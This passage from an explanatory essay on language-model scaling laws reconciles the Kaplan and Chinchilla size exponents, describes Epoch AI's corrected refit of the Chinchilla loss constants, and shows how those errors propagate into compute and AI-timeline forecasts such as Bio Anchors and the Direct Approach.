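Porian and colleagues reply that tuning had little to offer models with many tokens per parameter, because those models had enough updates for the untuned settings to suit them already. They also used their search data to estimate the exponent with ideal settings for every combination of model size and tokens per parameter. It moved away from Kaplan's by less than 0.032. Without the two smallest budgets, it was 0.489 with the actual settings and 0.50 with the ideal ones.

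This is reassuring for ratios below 20 tokens per parameter. They had no search data above 20, and assumed the error from imperfect settings there mirrors the error below 20. A search at, say, 60 would be a better test.

The experiment's small scale is another limitation. Chinchilla's compute budget is about 23,000 times the largest one in the main experiment, so the close match at 77 billion parameters is partly luck. Over so large a gap, even small choices change the prediction. Counting the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, barely changes the exponents but adds about 16 billion parameters to the predicted size. But Porian and colleagues were trying to explain Kaplan's result, and Kaplan's scale is the right one for that. All three faults matter less as models grow, because the output layer becomes a tiny share of the compute, a fixed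 warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer settings.

### Data quality as a rival explanation

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek found different exponents for different datasets. The exponent for OpenWebText2 was 0.578, which DeepSeek attributed to the dataset's high quality. According to Pearce and Song, the DeepSeek researchers speculated that cleaner data favours larger models and that this might explain part of the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla.

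Porian and colleagues used the same dataset and got 0.518. They suspect, but did not test, that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, since OpenWebText2 is small for the compute DeepSeek used. A model learns less from text it has already seen than from new text, so repetition would make adding parameters look more effective than adding data. Some of their own larger runs on OpenWebText2 may also have gone through the data up to four times because of a software problem, though they cite earlier work in which four passes did little harm.

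Whoever is right about 0.578, data quality can't account for much of the original disagreement. In Porian and colleagues' experiment, the exponents for the two datasets differ by at most 0.03 at each step, while the corrections change each exponent by about 0.34 in total. Even DeepSeek's figure is much closer to Chinchilla's exponent than to either of Kaplan's.

### How much of the gap comes from counting?

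On RefinedWeb, counting the output layer accounts for 0.13 of the total fall of 0.34, and warmup and tuning account for about 0.10 each. On OpenWebText2, the corresponding amounts are 0.17, 0.10 and 0.09. But Pearce and Song got a shift of 0.27 or 0.28 from parameter counting and small models alone, enough to explain the whole gap.

Part of the conflict disappears because the papers explain different exponents. Porian and colleagues start from the raw exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song aim for 0.73, which already includes Kaplan's correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer settings but went back to Kaplan's parameter count and long warmup, they got an exponent of 0.717, close to 0.73. Tuning the optimizer therefore has roughly the same effect on the exponent as Kaplan's batch-size formula, and an explanation that starts from 0.73 doesn't need to account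 for that part of the gap. An earlier study by Henighan and colleagues supports this. According to Porian and colleagues, it used Kaplan's parameter count and long warmup but tuned its smaller models, and its results roughly agree with an exponent of 0.73.

Porian and colleagues instead say that Pearce and Song got a lower figure because they missed the warmup problem. That explanation doesn't fit well with the 0.717, which comes from runs with the long warmup. The difference between 0.717 and 0.835 comes from the optimizer settings.

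With the tuned settings, counting and warmup together have to explain the remaining 0.22. Pearce and Song think counting at small scale is the main cause and expect warmup to have had only a minor effect, but Porian and colleagues found on RefinedWeb that warmup's effect was nearly as large as counting's. The 0.22 is hard to divide because both faults push small models towards too many tokens. If Porian and colleagues correct the count while the warmup is still too long, small models still need many tokens to get through the warmup, so the exponent may fall less than it otherwise would. They would then attribute the rest to warmup. Correcting warmup first might give counting a larger share. The 0.13 is the effect of correcting the count first, and it could be different at another point in the sequence.

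Still, counting probably has a smaller effect at this scale than Pearce and Song's equation implies. With Porian and colleagues' vocabulary and compute budgets, the equation gives an exponent of about 0.77 to 0.80 from counting alone, depending on the constants. The measured exponent was only 0.717, even with the long warmup added. Unless a long warmup somehow lowers the exponent, counting can raise it by at most 0.22 in these models.

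Porian and colleagues report no result that combines Kaplan's count with a short warmup and tuned settings, which would isolate the effect of counting. The closest is Pearce and Song's experiment, where the same five models gave 0.49 or 0.74 depending on the count. Those models had fewer than 5 million parameters, and the choice of count matters most at small sizes. Settling the question at Kaplan's scale might not require new training, because the parameter count enters only in the analysis and Porian and colleagues have released their data. Someone could reanalyze the tuned runs with Kaplan's count, provided those runs include enough small models trained for long enough.

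## What happens to a forecast when the scaling fit beneath it is wrong?

Porian and colleagues' tuned models support a size exponent near 0.50, but that exponent only describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. To predict how much data a future model will need, or how low its loss will go, a forecaster needs the other constants too. Many forecasters took these from the Chinchilla study's loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, but the study's values were wrong.

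### Two faults in the Chinchilla fit

*Chinchilla Scaling* recovered 245 training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper that shows each run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gives the model's size and compute, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01. *Chinchilla Scaling* dropped five runs that had very little data per parameter and strangely high losses, then fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

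| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Chinchilla, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.46 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.51 |

One fault was rounding. The Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on the number of training tokens, the rounding makes the data term about 13% too big at 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits removes most of the misfit.

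The rest came from the fitting program, which adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the error and stops when the steps no longer help much. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it. With more than 400 runs, this made every improvement look more than 400 times smaller, so the program stopped too early. One of the study's lead authors confirmed the problem after the first version of *Chinchilla Scaling* came out.

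Early stopping also explains why some of the published confidence intervals are implausibly narrow. For this method, Hoffmann and colleagues reported a size exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. They got this range by resampling their runs many times and refitting the formula each time, but the results hardly varied because the program barely left its starting point. The refit's 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, some 50 times as wide as the original. The refit team estimates that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs.

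The faulty fit implied a best ratio of roughly 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 and the study's other two methods supported that choice. The refit implies about 20. At Chinchilla's compute budget, it gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built. Including the five dropped runs changes the results a little. β rises to 0.45 and becomes much less certain, and the best ratio rises to 25.6 tokens per parameter, but the size exponent stays at 0.51.

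### One budget, four answers

Suppose a forecaster wants to know what a compute-optimal model would look like with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, or 5.88 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The laws give these answers:

| Law | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, adjusted | 126 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.006 | – |
| Chinchilla, as printed | 0.74 trillion | 133 trillion | 181 | 1.77 |
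| Chinchilla, before rounding | 0.95 trillion | 103 trillion | 108 | 1.77 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 15 | 1.86 |

The faulty constants overstate the data requirement by a factor of about 2.6, or 3.4 with the rounding. This error is far smaller than the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla, but it still raises the requirement from 39 trillion tokens of text to over 100 trillion. The refit is also uncertain at this scale. According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, it is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, which means 20 to 63 trillion tokens for this budget.

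The two predicted losses differ by only 0.09 nats, but loss falls so slowly at this scale that the gap corresponds to a large amount of compute. With the unrounded Chinchilla constants, a model would reach a loss of 1.86 with about 6 times Chinchilla's compute. With the refit constants, it would need 1,000 times. Most of the difference comes from E, the irreducible loss. E is 1.82 in the refit, so a model with a loss of 1.86 could improve by at most 0.04 nats, however much compute it used.

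Kaplan and colleagues would not have stood behind the first row of the table, because this budget is far beyond the point where they expected their laws to contradict each other. Their law for compute is L ∝ C^(−0.050). Their law for data is L ∝ D^(−0.095), which lets the loss fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) when data grows as slowly as in their recipe. At 5.88 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the compute law gives 1.21 nats, while the data law says that 0.8 trillion tokens can't get below 1.50. (These losses are for Kaplan's dataset and tokenizer, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the table.)

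Their estimate for the crossing point, around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, corresponds to about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. The crossing is hard to locate precisely because the two lines are nearly parallel. The paper gives two slightly different formulas for data growth, 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 and 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, with C in petaflop/s-days. The first puts the crossing at 1.1 × 10⁴ and the second at 1.1 × 10⁵.

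Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at the point where their two loss predictions cross might have extracted all the reliable information in text. The Chinchilla result suggests instead that the predictions crossed because Kaplan's training recipe used too little data.

### Forecasts that used these laws

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The formula for training compute is

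F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of human-speed thinking. H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many of those seconds pass before training can tell whether the model did well. K × P^α is the number of such episodes needed to train a model with P parameters. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

In a comment on nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton noted that Cotra's forecast had data growing as the 0.8 power of model size, while Chinchilla implied that data grows in direct proportion to model size. For a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones, this difference multiplies the required data and compute by 10. Cotra's forecast was still much closer to Chinchilla than to Kaplan, whose compute-optimal recipe has data growing as only the 0.37 power of model size.

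A factor of 10 is also small next to the forecast's other uncertainties. Cotra's median estimates for brain-sized neural networks run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOPs depending on the horizon length, which Cotra calls the report's biggest source of uncertainty. The extra compute would lengthen Cotra's timeline, but a different error seems to have made it too long. Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), according to a 2025 review by John Crox cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

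Epoch AI's Direct Approach depends much more heavily on the Chinchilla fit. Barnett and Besiroglu's *Direct approach* (2023) uses the loss formula to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model whose output an expert can't tell from a human's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game in which a judge reads a scientific text until they are, say, 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it. The judge needs more text when the model is better.

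The loss formula gives the number of tokens a judge must read to tell the model's text from human text. If L is the model's loss and E is the true unpredictability of human text, each token gives an ideal judge L − E nats of evidence on average. A judge who starts undecided needs ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to be 90% sure, and so has to read about 2.2/(L − E) tokens. Human judges need more tokens, so the method multiplies this number by a slowdown factor.

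Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines the result with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to get dates. Its default inputs give a median of 2029 for transformative AI. Under these inputs, a model must fool a human judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, and the human needs about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge (the "slowdown factor"). Taking the middle of each range, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, so L − E has to fall to about 0.0055 nats. That takes about 10³⁴ FLOPs with the constants listed on the page, and about 8 × 10³¹ with the refit, roughly 140 times less. Epoch AI also scales its estimates down towards 10²⁵ FLOPs because the method gives an upper bound, which would reduce the difference to a factor of about 35.

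The same correction means that reaching a loss of 1.86 takes much more compute, while producing human-like text takes much less. The Direct Approach estimate depends only on how far the loss is above the floor. In the refit, the floor is higher and the remaining loss shrinks faster as compute grows. A summary posted under Convergence Analysis' article likewise says that correcting the fit shortens the model's timelines.

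The interactive model's page still lists the rounded exponents, and its log of updates ends in March 2024, a month before the refit came out. The page also gives A as 306 instead of 406.4, apparently a typing error, but this changes the compute requirement by a factor of only about 2. The forecast did allow for some error in the fit. It draws β from a distribution centred on 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the refit's 0.366 is less than two standard deviations away. That distribution is far wider than the interval in the Chinchilla paper.

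When Epoch AI published its refit, *Chinchilla Scaling*, it listed other work that relied on the old constants and warned that many of the results might need revision. The list includes studies of the trade-off between training and running costs, a calculation of training's carbon footprint, and nostalgebraist's widely read post *chinchilla's wild implications*, which argued that developers might be running out of data.

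The refit still predicts a shortage of training text, but a later one. Suppose the world had 100 trillion usable tokens (a made-up figure) and developers used each one once. A compute-optimal run would use them all at about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs under the unrounded Chinchilla constants, and at 4.1 × 10²⁷ under the refit, which is about seven times as much compute.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. They found that, for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This approach avoids any error in E, but forecasters still have to choose the ratio.

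### How far can the corrected fit be trusted?

Two recent papers reach rather different conclusions about the Chinchilla fit. In one, Schaeffer and colleagues reran Epoch AI's fitting code with three versions of the models' parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with all three, and they concluded that developers can keep relying on it.

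They also deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the recommended ratio but leaves it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every model does more harm, because it changes small models by a much larger percentage than big ones. When they shifted the counts by up to 40 million in either direction, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays at the refit's 0.366, the size exponent falls from 0.65 to 0.43 as α rises across that range. Subtracting parameters raises the exponent, and Kaplan and his colleagues erred in the same direction when they left out embeddings. A shift of 40 million is extreme, though, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters.

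All these tests keep the Chinchilla formula and the original training runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, questioned the formula. In it, adding parameters lowers the loss by the same amount no matter how much data the model trains on. The team, at Meta, estimated the slopes of the loss directly from 404 training runs released with *Predictable Scale* and found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. They proposed a formula with one more constant:

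L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, model size and data reinforce each other, as they do in a loss formula that Kaplan and colleagues used. Videau and colleagues got a k of 0.41 for the *Predictable Scale* runs and 0.31 for 134 runs of their own. They then tested both formulas on runs larger than any they had fitted. For their own models, the average error in the predicted loss fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.7% with theirs. For the *Predictable Scale* models, the error hardly changed (2.5% against 2.3%).

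The paper says the two formulas' recommended ratios differ 100-fold at frontier scale, but the figures in its appendix differ by a factor of only about 10 to 20. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the Chinchilla formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter and the new one recommends 20 to 40. These figures are extrapolated to nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main grid. They also apply only to the *Predictable Scale* data, where the best ratio falls as compute grows. In Meta's own runs, the ratio recommended by the new formula rises with compute.

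These findings don't overturn the result of Schaeffer and colleagues. When Videau and colleagues fitted their formula to the original Chinchilla runs, they got a k of 0.77, and the formula predicted losses about as well as the old one. The ratio of 20 therefore looks sound for DeepMind's runs, but we have less reason to expect it with a different dataset or training recipe. Videau and colleagues warn that poorly tuned training settings can hide the interaction between size and data or shift the best ratio.

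Their results are more troubling for forecasts that depend on E, the loss floor. For Meta's own runs, the Chinchilla formula gives a floor of 1.75 nats and the new formula gives 1.14. None of the runs is large enough to show the loss levelling off, so the data can't distinguish a high floor from a slow decline. The Direct Approach depends on that distinction because it extrapolates to within 0.0055 nats of the floor.

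Fitting choices matter too, and many papers don't report them. *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 provided analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute.

The survey's own experiments show two ways a fit can go wrong. In one, the survey refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data, starting the fitting program from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. The program returned almost the same constants, even though a search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit. In the other, the survey used only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, and the estimated best ratio for budgets above 10²² FLOPs was below 18. Using only models trained on 22 or more raised that estimate above 22. A forecaster who sees only the final formula can't detect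 either problem. Epoch AI could check the Chinchilla fit only because the paper's figure was a vector graphic, which let the team extract the position and colour of every dot.
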